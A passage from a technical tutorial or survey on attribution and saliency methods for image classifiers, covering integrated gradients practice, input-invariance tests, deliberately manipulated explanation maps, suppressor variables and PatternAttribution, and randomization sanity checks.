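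Smoothing can also make a map look better without making it more accurate. One option in pytorch-grad-cam averages six maps from flipped and slightly brighter or darker copies of the image, which centres the map better on the object. Another keeps only the main pattern in the weighted activations, which removes much of the noise. Both are off by default, and the documentation presents them as ways to get "nice looking CAMs".

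### A recipe for one photograph

This procedure explains a ResNet-50's prediction with Captum and checks it with pytorch-grad-cam:

1. Switch the network to evaluation mode, which turns off random steps such as dropout. Check that it returns logits, and note the predicted class and the runner-up.
2. Send a black image through the same preprocessing as the photograph, and record its logit for the predicted class.
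3. Run integrated gradients for that class with the black image as the baseline, and ask for the completeness gap (`return_convergence_delta=True`).
4. Compare the gap with the change in the logit. If the photograph scores 14 and the black image 2, the attributions should add up to 12. A total of 10.8 leaves a gap of 10%, twice the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, so increase the steps.
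5. Once the gap is small, double the steps again and compare the two maps pixel by pixel, because errors in individual pixels can cancel in the total.
6. Repeat with a second baseline, and once with `multiply_by_inputs=False`, which leaves out the multiplication by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, recommend this comparison because the multiplication can carry the outlines of the photograph into the map.
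7. Run Grad-CAM on `layer4[-1]` for the predicted class and for the runner-up. If the two maps look alike, they do not explain why the network preferred one class to the other.
8. Add up the colour channels, draw the map on a scale centred on zero, and save the library version, baseline, number of steps, layer and any limit on the values.

Integrated gradients may run out of memory at step 3 because Captum puts all 50 copies of the photograph into one batch. Using fewer copies avoids this but makes the sum less accurate. Setting `internal_batch_size` makes Captum process the copies in smaller groups, which takes longer but keeps all 50.

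## Shifts that change the explanation but not the prediction

Preprocessing changes the numbers that represent a picture but not the picture itself, so an explanation should not depend on it. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested this by adding a constant to every input, adjusting the network so that its predictions stayed the same, and checking whether the attributions did too. The attributions changed for several methods, including integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

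### A shift that the bias absorbs

A neuron in the first layer computes $w^\top x + b$. If every input $x$ becomes $x + m$, the weighted sum changes by $w^\top m$, and subtracting that amount from the bias cancels the change:

$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

With this correction in every first-layer neuron, the network's activations, its output and the gradient with respect to the input all stay the same. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the attributions should then stay the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

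A linear model with two pixels shows how a method can fail. The original network is $f_1 = 2a + b$, and the input is (0.5, 1). Subtracting 1 from each pixel gives the input (−0.5, 0), and the network corrected for this shift is $f_2 = 2a + b + 3$. Both networks output 2 on their respective inputs.

| Method | $f_1$ at (0.5, 1) | $f_2$ at (−0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
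| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline moved to (−1, −1) | – | (1, 1) |

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness in every case. With the zero baseline, the attributions for $f_2$ add up to 2 − 3 = −1 because $f_2$ outputs 3 at (0, 0). Implementation invariance does not help here either, because $f_1$ and $f_2$ are different functions that agree only after the shift.

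If 0 is black and 1 is white in the original encoding, then −1 is black and 0 is white in the shifted one. The zero baseline is therefore a black image for the first network and a white image for the second. Integrated gradients on $f_1$ with a white baseline also gives (−1, 0).

### The test on handwritten digits

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST with a fully connected network of three layers, each with 1,024 ReLU units. They trained it on images with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second network for values from −1 to 0 by correcting the biases. Both classified 98.3% of the images correctly. The researchers compared the two networks' maps by eye:

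| Method | Same map for both networks? |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes |
| Gradient times input | No |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | No |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | No |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Yes |
| PatternAttribution | Yes |

The gradient and guided backpropagation pass because they depend only on weights and activations, which the shift does not change. Passing is not enough to make a method's explanations good, since guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for different classes. Gradient times input fails because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. In the shifted encoding, the white strokes of the digit have the value 0 and get zero attribution, while the background has the value −1 and can get large attributions. PatternAttribution, which estimates from the data which part of the input carries the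 signal, passes because it uses covariances, which do not change when a constant is added.

Whether SmoothGrad has the fault depends on the method it is applied to. It passed when the researchers applied it to the gradient or to integrated gradients with a black baseline, and failed when they applied it to gradient times input or to integrated gradients with a zero baseline. On the linear model, the noisy copies of an input all have the same gradient and average out to that input, so smoothed gradient times input still gives (1, 1) and (−1, 0).

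The experiment did not include Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM must pass because it uses only the activations and gradients of a late layer. DeepLIFT depends on its baseline in the same way as integrated gradients.

### Planting a cat in the map

The shift can also differ from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered box to every digit and corrected the biases again. The box then appeared in the maps from gradient times input, relevance propagation, and integrated gradients with either baseline. The black baseline failed this time because the researchers defined it as a uniform image with the lowest pixel value in the data, so it did not include the box.

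They could even choose the picture in advance. For gradient times input, the shift that produces a desired map $\hat{s}$ for one particular image $x$ is, pixel by pixel,

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f_1 / \partial x} - x$$

In the linear example, suppose someone wants the map (0, 5) instead of (1, 1). The formula gives the shift (−0.5, 4), so the input becomes (0, 5) and the corrected network becomes $2a + b - 3$. The output is still 2, and gradient times input now gives (0, 5).

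The researchers used a hand-drawn cat as the target map. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 to keep the digit visible, and the cat still appeared in every map except PatternAttribution's. They point out that a person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but might miss a misleading explanation of an audio or language model.

Cancelling an input shift with the biases is harder in a convolutional network. In a fully connected layer, every neuron has its own bias, so the biases can cancel any fixed pattern added to the input. A convolutional filter uses one bias for all positions, so it can cancel a uniform shift, except near padded edges, but not a checkered box. To cancel a pattern like that, the network would need an extra step that subtracts it.

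### Moving the baseline with the data

The standard reply is that the baseline is also an input, so anyone who shifts the data must shift the baseline too. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) states this as affine scale invariance, an axiom requiring attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, provided the baseline and model are converted too. For example, a baseline of 0 °C becomes 32 °F. Keeping the number 0 would compare the input with 0 °F, or about −18 °C.

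This requirement predates the criticism. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that a family of methods satisfies it, including Aumann-Shapley, the cost-sharing form of integrated gradients. Multiplying a feature by $c$ multiplies its distance from the baseline by $c$ and divides the gradient by $c$, so the product stays the same. Adding a constant changes neither the distance nor the gradient.

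The reply also covers the checkered box, because the axiom applies to each feature separately and so every pixel can have its own shift. If the baseline is a black image plus the same checkered box, the path from baseline to input produces the same activations as before the shift, and integrated gradients returns the original map. Taking the minimum for each pixel, instead of one minimum for the whole dataset, would also have worked on MNIST, where every pixel is black in some image.

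*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* repeated the test and reports a result that seems to contradict this. Moving the zero baseline restored the map after a uniform shift, but adding the same cross to the baseline did not restore it after a cross-shaped shift. The algebra rules out the second result for a correctly adjusted network, so the cause is probably in the experiment. The paper's explanation depends on how uncertain the network is about uniform images, and a baseline with a cross on it is not uniform.

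The criticism therefore exposes an unexamined baseline, not a fault in the formula of integrated gradients. When the baseline stays plain black, the map correctly assigns attribution to the checkered box, because the corrected network responds differently when the box is missing. But the reply only helps a user who knows about the shift. Someone who receives only the second network and its data has no reason to put a checkered box into the baseline. Averaging over training examples, as expected gradients does, avoids this problem because the examples already include the shift.

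Gradient times input and relevance propagation have no adjustable baseline, so their users can correct for a shift only by re-centring the data. Kindermans and colleagues say that normalising the data to undo the shift would let many of the methods pass their test, but they do not consider this a systematic solution, since other transformations might still make the methods fail.

### The same function added to every logit

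A different shift happens at the output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g(x)$ to the logit of every class. The softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{S_c(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

The probabilities are the same for every input, and so is the training loss. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything. For example, let the logit for "cat" be $2a$ and the logit for "dog" be $a$, and let $b$ be a corner pixel that neither uses. At (1, 1), adding $10b$ to both logits has these effects:

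| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cat" | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient of the "cat" logit | (2, 0) | (2, 10) |
| Gradient of the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient of the probability of "cat" | (0.20, 0) | (0.20, 0) |

A map of the "cat" logit now highlights a pixel that has no influence on the classification. The problem is the choice of output, so moving the baseline does not help. It can be fixed by explaining the difference between two logits, or by subtracting the mean over all classes, as the DeepLIFT paper proposes.

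Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG-19 by summing the activations in the top left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplying the sum by 10 and adding it to every logit. This leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted the top left corner for a soccer ball, a maze and a dog, while maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Standard Grad-CAM averages the gradients, so the added term raises every feature map's weight equally, which should brighten all active cells and not just the corner. Their code may therefore have skipped the averaging, but the Grad-CAM map changes either way. They warn that someone could upload such a network to a public repository, and people who checked only its predictions would not notice.

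Explaining probabilities has its own drawback, because their gradients almost vanish when the network is confident. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that gradients of the loss can change a lot when the loss itself barely changes. For example, adding $0.001 \sin(10{,}000x)$ changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by 10.

Logit gradients can be changed arbitrarily without changing the prediction, yet they usually highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because an ordinary classifier also learns, as a side effect, what images of each class look like, and the logit gradient reflects this knowledge. To test this, they trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, with a penalty that encouraged the side effect in one version and discouraged it in another. The gradients were clearer in the first version and noisiest in the second,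 although the second was more accurate (74.87% against 72.20%). The clarity of a gradient map is therefore a poor guide to how well a network classifies. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation, but their argument does not require going that far, because the gradients of differences between logits are not arbitrary in this way.

### Maps altered on purpose

The constant shift changes both the network and the encoding of every input. Other researchers have altered maps by changing only the input or only the network's weights. A small change to the input can alter the map when the gradient jumps. The function $\max(a, b)$ outputs 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but its gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second.

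Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes to 512 ImageNet photographs that were too small for people to notice and kept the predicted class the same. These changes shifted the gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients maps to other parts of the picture. In one photograph of a truck, the map moved to a cloud. Integrated gradients was the hardest to disturb. Even random changes of the same size left less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the change, so some of this instability occurs without an attacker. Ghorbani and colleagues blame the network rather than the methods, since each map correctly describes the gradient at its own input.

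Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their choice. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its map looked like the map of a cat, while barely changing the outputs. This worked for all six methods they tried, including PatternAttribution, so passing the constant-shift test does not protect a method against this attack. They trace the problem to sharp bends in the network's function and recommend smoothing. In the $\max$ example, SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.1 gives about (0.53, 0.47) at the first point and (0.47, 0.53) at the second. Smoothed maps were also much harder to manipulate when the attack targeted them directly. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) instead adds protection during training by penalising how quickly the gradient changes.

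Smoothing the map does not help when the weights have been trained to produce misleading maps. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained three ImageNet networks with an extra penalty that rewarded such maps. The resulting maps highlighted the frame of the picture, or swapped the explanations for an elephant and a fire engine. Top-1 accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points and top-5 accuracy by about 1. The effect held across the whole validation set, and a network retrained to fool one method often fooled others. In another experiment, they retrained an income classifier so that relevance propagation no longer assigned relevance to race and sex. An auditor could still test the predictions directly by changing those two entries and rerunning the network.

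By 2026 researchers had extended these attacks to other kinds of model. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text, whose maps show how well each patch fits a word. On ImageNet, the most important patches before and after the attack overlapped by 45–55%, while no probability changed by more than 0.004. On the Flickr30k photographs the overlap was 73–87%. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, added inaudible changes to recordings and distorted the maps of systems that detect faked audio, without changing their predictions. Kindermans and colleagues worried about cases like this, because a map of a recording is harder to check than a map of a handwritten digit.

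## Signals and distractors in the input

Even a perfect linear model can put a large weight on a feature that holds no information about the answer, and most attribution methods then credit that feature. PatternAttribution, which also withstood the constant shifts of the input, was designed to fix this fault, which can occur without a shift or an attacker.

### Weights that cancel noise

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the problem for recordings of brain activity. Suppose one sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first leaves the brain signal, so the best linear model gives the sensors weights of 1 and −1. Anyone judging by the size of the weights would conclude that both sensors detect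 brain activity equally well.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, turn this into a small model of the data, where $y$ is the answer and $\varepsilon$ is random noise:

$$x = y\,(1, 0) + \varepsilon\,(1, 1)$$

The first feature is $y + \varepsilon$ and the second is $\varepsilon$, so the weights $(1, -1)$ recover $y$ exactly. The argument needs four terms:

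- The **filter** is the weight vector $w = (1, -1)$, which extracts the answer from the input.
- The **pattern** is the direction $a = (1, 0)$ in which the data move when the answer changes.
- The **signal** is the part of the input that carries the answer, $s = a\,y$.
- The **distractor** is the rest, $d = \varepsilon\,(1, 1)$, which the filter cancels.

If $y = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, the input is (3, 2), the sum of the signal (1, 0) and the distractor (2, 2). Gradient times input gives (3, −2). Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline give the same result, as does the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation. Only (1, 0) of this attribution comes from the signal, and the remaining (2, −2) comes from the distractor. The distractor's two values cancel, so the attributions still add up to the output of 1 and a completeness check does not reveal the problem.

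The distractor largely determines the direction of the filter:

| Pattern | Direction of the distractor | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (1, −2) |
| (1, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (2, −2) |

Changing the distractor changes the direction of the weights, while changing the pattern only rescales them, so the weights alone are not enough to locate the signal.

### Recovering the pattern from the data

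The data can reveal it. If $a\,y$ captures the whole signal, what remains of the input should not vary together with the output $y = w^\top x$. Setting the covariance of $x - a\,y$ with $y$ to zero gives

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\mathrm{var}(y)} = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{var}(y)}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the example, let $y$ have variance 1 and $\varepsilon$ variance 4. Then

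$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is the pattern. Filter and pattern point the same way if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but brain recordings almost never have uncorrelated channels.

Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 measurements from 64 sensors. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and noise 30%. The weights of three classifiers correlated with the true pattern at 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76, while the patterns computed from the same weights reached 0.96 to 0.99. But the covariance between each sensor and the class label, which involves no classifier, did equally well. So a pattern describes the data at least as much as it describes the model.

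Neuroscientists still use the formula. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, for example, multiplies its classifiers' weights by the covariance matrix before interpreting them.

### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks. They noticed that each existing method makes an implicit assumption about which part of a neuron's input is signal. For the input (3, 2), multiplying each estimated signal by the weights gives:

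| What the method treats as signal | Estimated signal | Attribution | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole input | (3, 2) | (3, −2) | Undefined |
| The part along the weights | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.76 |
| The part along the pattern | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

Gradient times input makes the first assumption, and the deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation make the second. Each of the three attributions sums to 1, so completeness does not distinguish them. Integrated gradients would also return (1, 0) if its baseline were the distractor, (2, 2). Estimating the distractor therefore amounts to using the data to choose a baseline.

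The last column shows the researchers' quality measure for a signal estimator $S$:

$$\rho(S) = 1 - \max_v \,\mathrm{corr}\big(w^\top x,\; v^\top (x - S(x))\big)$$

The remainder $x - S(x)$ should contain only the distractor. The measure is 1 minus the correlation between the output and its best linear reconstruction from this remainder, $v^\top(x - S(x))$. In the example, using the weights as the estimator leaves half of $y$ in the remainder, which gives a correlation of 0.24. Using the pattern leaves only noise. The measure does not work for an estimator that counts the whole input as signal, because the remainder is zero.

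ReLUs complicate the estimate. A neuron with a ReLU only has to cancel the distractor in the inputs that activate it, and that distractor may differ from the one in other inputs. Kindermans and colleagues therefore compute one pattern for activating inputs and another for the rest. If $\mathbb{E}_+$ is the average over activating inputs, the first is

$$a_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{w^\top\big(\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]\big)}$$

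PatternNet runs the usual backward pass with $a_+$ in place of each neuron's weights and produces a picture of the estimated signal. PatternAttribution instead uses the entry-by-entry product of the weights and $a_+$, and produces a map of contributions. If a third feature copies the answer but has a weight of 0, its pattern entry is 1, so PatternNet highlights it even though it does not affect the model's output. PatternAttribution gives it $0 \times 1 = 0$.

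The researchers tested both ideas on VGG-16. They estimated the patterns from half of the ImageNet training images, which took three to four hours on four GPUs, and measured quality on 50,000 validation images. The weights were somewhat better than random directions in the first layer and hardly better in the higher layers. The learned patterns did much better in every layer. In the fully connected layers, the separate patterns for active and inactive neurons did best.

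They also covered 9 by 9 pixel patches with the average colour, in order of attribution, and recorded how fast the prediction collapsed. The two-pattern estimator performed best by a large margin. The single linear pattern did worse than the weights, although it had scored better on the quality measure. Both pattern estimators treat each neuron separately and then combine the results, so a good estimate for single neurons does not guarantee a good map for the network.

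### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call a feature like the second one in the example a suppressor variable. It has no association with the target on its own, but it improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A blood marker for a disease may have different normal levels in men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct the marker, and a doctor who sees sex in the explanation may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk.

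They propose that an explanation should call a feature important only if the feature is statistically dependent on the target. This requirement let them build a benchmark with known correct answers, consisting of 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The signal occupied the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor occupied the upper left and upper right, so any importance assigned to pixels in the right half was an error. They trained linear classifiers and scored each method by how well it separated signal pixels from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

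At the strongest signal, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and the linear pattern scored close to 1, while LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near one input, stayed at about 0.6. SHAP and relevance propagation fell in between. Relevance propagation assigned more relevance to the corner with only the distractor than to the corner with only the signal. For each of the three top-scoring methods, the map for a single image nearly matched its average map and barely resembled the image, which is a poor result for methods meant to explain one prediction.

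*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich et al., 2023) derives the attributions that many methods give on a two-feature problem with correlated noise. In one setting, with a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor has a slightly larger weight than the informative feature. The gradient, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all attribute importance to the suppressor. The paper's formula for integrated gradients is wrong because it contains squared feature values, which a linear model cannot produce. The correct attribution is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its baseline, which is still non-zero unless the two are equal.

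### Benchmarks with shapes

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the test to nonlinear problems. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. They used four tasks, one linear and three nonlinear, with 40,000 images for each combination of task and background. They applied sixteen attribution methods to a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network.

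Smoothing the background noise creates suppressors. Neighbouring pixels then have similar noise, so the network can use a pixel beside the shape to estimate and subtract the noise in a pixel inside it. In most cases the attributions were worse on smoothed backgrounds than on unsmoothed ones. When the shapes could move and rotate on a smoothed background, an edge detector beat nearly every method. As Clark and colleagues acknowledge, the shapes in that task stood out strongly, which favours edge detection. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task and best of all on one nonlinear task, but worse when the shapes moved, which makes sense because they learn one fixed pattern per neuron.

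The benchmark also used default settings and a zero baseline, so its ranking applies to the methods as people commonly run them, not with the settings and baseline that work best for each.

### Answers that lie in a combination

The nonlinear task on which the pattern methods did best exposes a gap in the definition of importance. Every image in that task contains both shapes. In one class both are brighter than the background or both are darker, and in the other class one is brighter and one is darker. A single pixel of the T is therefore bright equally often in both classes, so on its own it has no association with the class. The requirement of Wilming and colleagues would rule it out along with the suppressors. Clark and colleagues count the shapes as important because they built the class out of them. This conflicts with the earlier definition, although they write that the two agree.

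*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless makes the requirement a necessary condition for most uses of attributions. A version revised in April 2026 lists the discovery of diseases caused by interacting genes among those uses. Genes that matter only together may each show no association with the disease, so the condition would exclude discoveries it is supposed to protect. The paper's broader argument is stronger. Researchers usually design an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards, but the paper argues that they should start with a user's question, formally define a correct answer, and only then design and test a method.

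*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method that tries to remove suppressors from explanations of nonlinear models. It first approximates the network near one input with a linear model, as LIME does. It then applies the pattern formula locally, computing how each feature varies together with the linear model's output across the training examples, with more weight on those near the input.

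One published example has three features, $x = (s_1 + d,\; s_2 - d,\; d)$, and the class depends on the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The function $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$ computes $s_1 s_2$ exactly, using $x_3$ as a suppressor to cancel $d$. At $s_1 = 1$, $s_2 = 2$ and $d = 1$, the input is (2, 1, 1) and the gradient is (2, 1, −1). The covariance formula gives (2, 1, 0), up to a constant factor, so the suppressor gets zero attribution.

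The paper states that this works for any symmetric local weighting, but the derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset, and weighting by closeness changes them. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ all have variance 1 and the weights follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 around the input, the result is proportional to (11, 7, −2), and the suppressor regains some credit. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the result approaches the gradient, so the method gains local detail but removes less of the suppressors' credit.

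On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the nonlinear tasks tested, except that edge detectors matched or beat it when the shapes moved on a smoothed background. On brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack such sharp edges, the edge detectors failed in the examples shown and PatternLocal's maps lay closer to the lesions. The researchers tuned every method's settings against the true answers on validation images, which makes the comparison fair, but a user with a real network has no true answers to tune against. PatternLocal also needs training data in which the same position means roughly the same thing, as in medical scans but rarely in ordinary photographs.

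### What the model computes and where the information lies

The model does use the second feature, although critics usually call crediting a suppressor a false positive. In the example with input (3, 2), changing only the second number to 0 raises the output from 1 to 3. If the sensor that supplies this feature fails, the predictions fail too. The attribution of −2 correctly describes the function, and replacing it with 0 would hide a real dependence.

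The critics instead consider a change in the heartbeat itself. If it grows stronger by 1, both sensors rise, the input becomes (4, 3), and the output stays at 1. Haufe and colleagues conclude from a similar example that intervening on the suppressor would not affect the model's output. This is true of a change in the world that reaches both sensors, but not of a change to one entry of the input. Attribution methods that vary one feature at a time describe the latter kind of change.

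The two sides are therefore answering different questions. Someone building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals wants accurate predictions and needs to know which sensors the model depends on. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs also needs to know what the model depends on, and Wilming and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on the model is useful for debugging. A surgeon deciding where it is safe to cut needs to know where the brain activity is, and the weights of an accurate model can indicate the wrong location. For the surgeon, and for a scientist looking for the causes of a disease, the pattern is the better guide, at least when the relationship is close to linear.

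Wilming and colleagues suggest combining the two by keeping only features that the model uses and that are associated with the target. In the linear example this keeps the first feature and drops the second, as PatternAttribution does. It is unclear how much difference this would make in practice, because they consider it hard to estimate how strongly suppressors affect explanations of real data.

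An attribution can be correct about a model and still mislead someone judging it. Suppose an employer's test gives men five points more than equally able women, and a hiring model subtracts five points from men's scores. An attribution method that credits sex is correct about the model, but an auditor may take the result as evidence of discrimination. Removing sex from the model would bring back the test's bias. To judge the model, the auditor has to know how test scores relate to ability in each group, and no attribution computed from the model alone contains that information.

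## Randomization tests

An explanation of a network's predictions should at least depend on the network. If the trained weights are replaced with random numbers, the network no longer recognises anything, and its attribution map should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and found that some popular methods fail them.

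### Random weights and shuffled labels

The parameter randomization test compares a trained network's attribution map with the map from the same network after some or all of its weights have been randomized. The cascading version starts at the output layer and randomizes one more layer at each step, recomputing the map each time, until no trained weights are left. The independent version randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the others trained, to show which layers the map depends on.

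The label randomization test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a second network on the shuffled data. A picture of a 3 may now be labelled 7, so the network can only memorise the images. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled data, but their accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. If a method gives the same map for this network and one trained on the true labels, it cannot be explaining how images relate to their labels.

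The researchers ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps. They ran both tests on a convolutional and a fully connected network trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothes. They compared maps by the rank correlation of their pixels, once with the signs of the attributions and once with absolute values. For ImageNet they added two measures of visual similarity: the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures, and a correlation between the directions of their edges. A gradient map compared with a map of random numbers scored about 0 on all four measures.

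### Which maps changed

Randomizing the weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps. Training on shuffled labels changed both of these and the SmoothGrad map. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass. Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure, though. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed as high as those of the methods that failed, probably because smooth, coarse maps have little fine structure to lose.

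Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which had produced the clearest pictures in the Grad-CAM studies with people, barely changed as the weights became random. In one example, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture of a child's hand X-ray for a network trained to estimate age from bones as for one with completely random weights. Its maps did change for a network trained on digits with shuffled labels, but most of the digit still had positive attributions.

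Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that part of the result for random weights came from a bug in the code, which kept the maps of both guided methods identical when the randomization reached the early layers. Their own maps from guided backpropagation still did not change when they randomized the last layer, which determines the predicted class.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The bird in the photograph was still visible in their maps after several steps of randomization, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. But the signs were scrambled, and the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

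### The edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data, so it cannot explain a prediction. Its output still looks very similar to some attribution maps. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a photograph by its edge map, the result looked much like the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. A viewer who knows that the photograph shows a bird can easily take the bird's outline as evidence that the network used the bird to make its prediction.

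Convolution can produce edges in a gradient map without any training. Suppose a network slides a filter with the arbitrary weights (2, −1) along a row of pixels, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. If the row has four dark pixels of value 0 followed by many bright ones of value 1, the gradient is 0 at the dark pixels, 2 at the first bright pixel and 1 at the later ones (taking the ReLU's slope at zero as 0). The gradient at each pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout an area of uniform brightness and changes at its border, so the border stands out.

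### A sparse image times any gradient

Integrated gradients and gradient times input keep the look of the image for a simpler reason, which is the multiplication at the end. Take a strip of six pixels in which only the middle two are lit, and two unrelated random gradients, A and B:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
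| Gradient A | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Gradient B | −1.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| A times image | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B times image | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The rank correlation between the absolute values of the two gradients is 0.03, but between the absolute values of the two products it is 0.92. Both products show the lit pixels on an empty background, as the product of the input with any other gradient would. The correlation between the products is −0.2 when the signs are kept.

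Sundararajan and Taly (2018) made this point in defence of integrated gradients in *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which had compared only absolute values. About 80% of the pixels in an MNIST digit are black, and with a black baseline they get zero attribution whatever the weights are. When Sundararajan and Taly left these pixels out, the correlation between the trained and the randomized network's attributions fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. Multiplying a digit by each of two unrelated random vectors gives products with about the same correlation, 0.42, so the remaining correlation did not reflect anything the network had learned. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.

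As the weights became random, the score for the original class dropped, and the sum of the attributions approached zero with it, as completeness requires. This is not visible in a picture because the software rescales every map to the same range of brightness. Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the test had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy, and they agreed that the pictures need more care. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* then reported signed correlations alongside the absolute ones. The two sides therefore agree on the numbers, and the remaining problem is that someone looking at an unsigned map of a digit cannot tell a trained network from a random one.

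Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how much of the similarity comes from multiplying by the difference between input and baseline. On Inception, integrated gradients without this factor looked random once the top three layers were randomized, and its SSIM with the original map was about half that of the usual version. On a BERT movie-review sentiment model, both versions became unrelated to the original after randomization. Embeddings have no visible outline, and summing positive and negative values within each token cancels most of what the factor contributes. The averages come from only ten examples each, but they suggest that the failure on images does not carry over to text.

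### Input recovery by guided backpropagation

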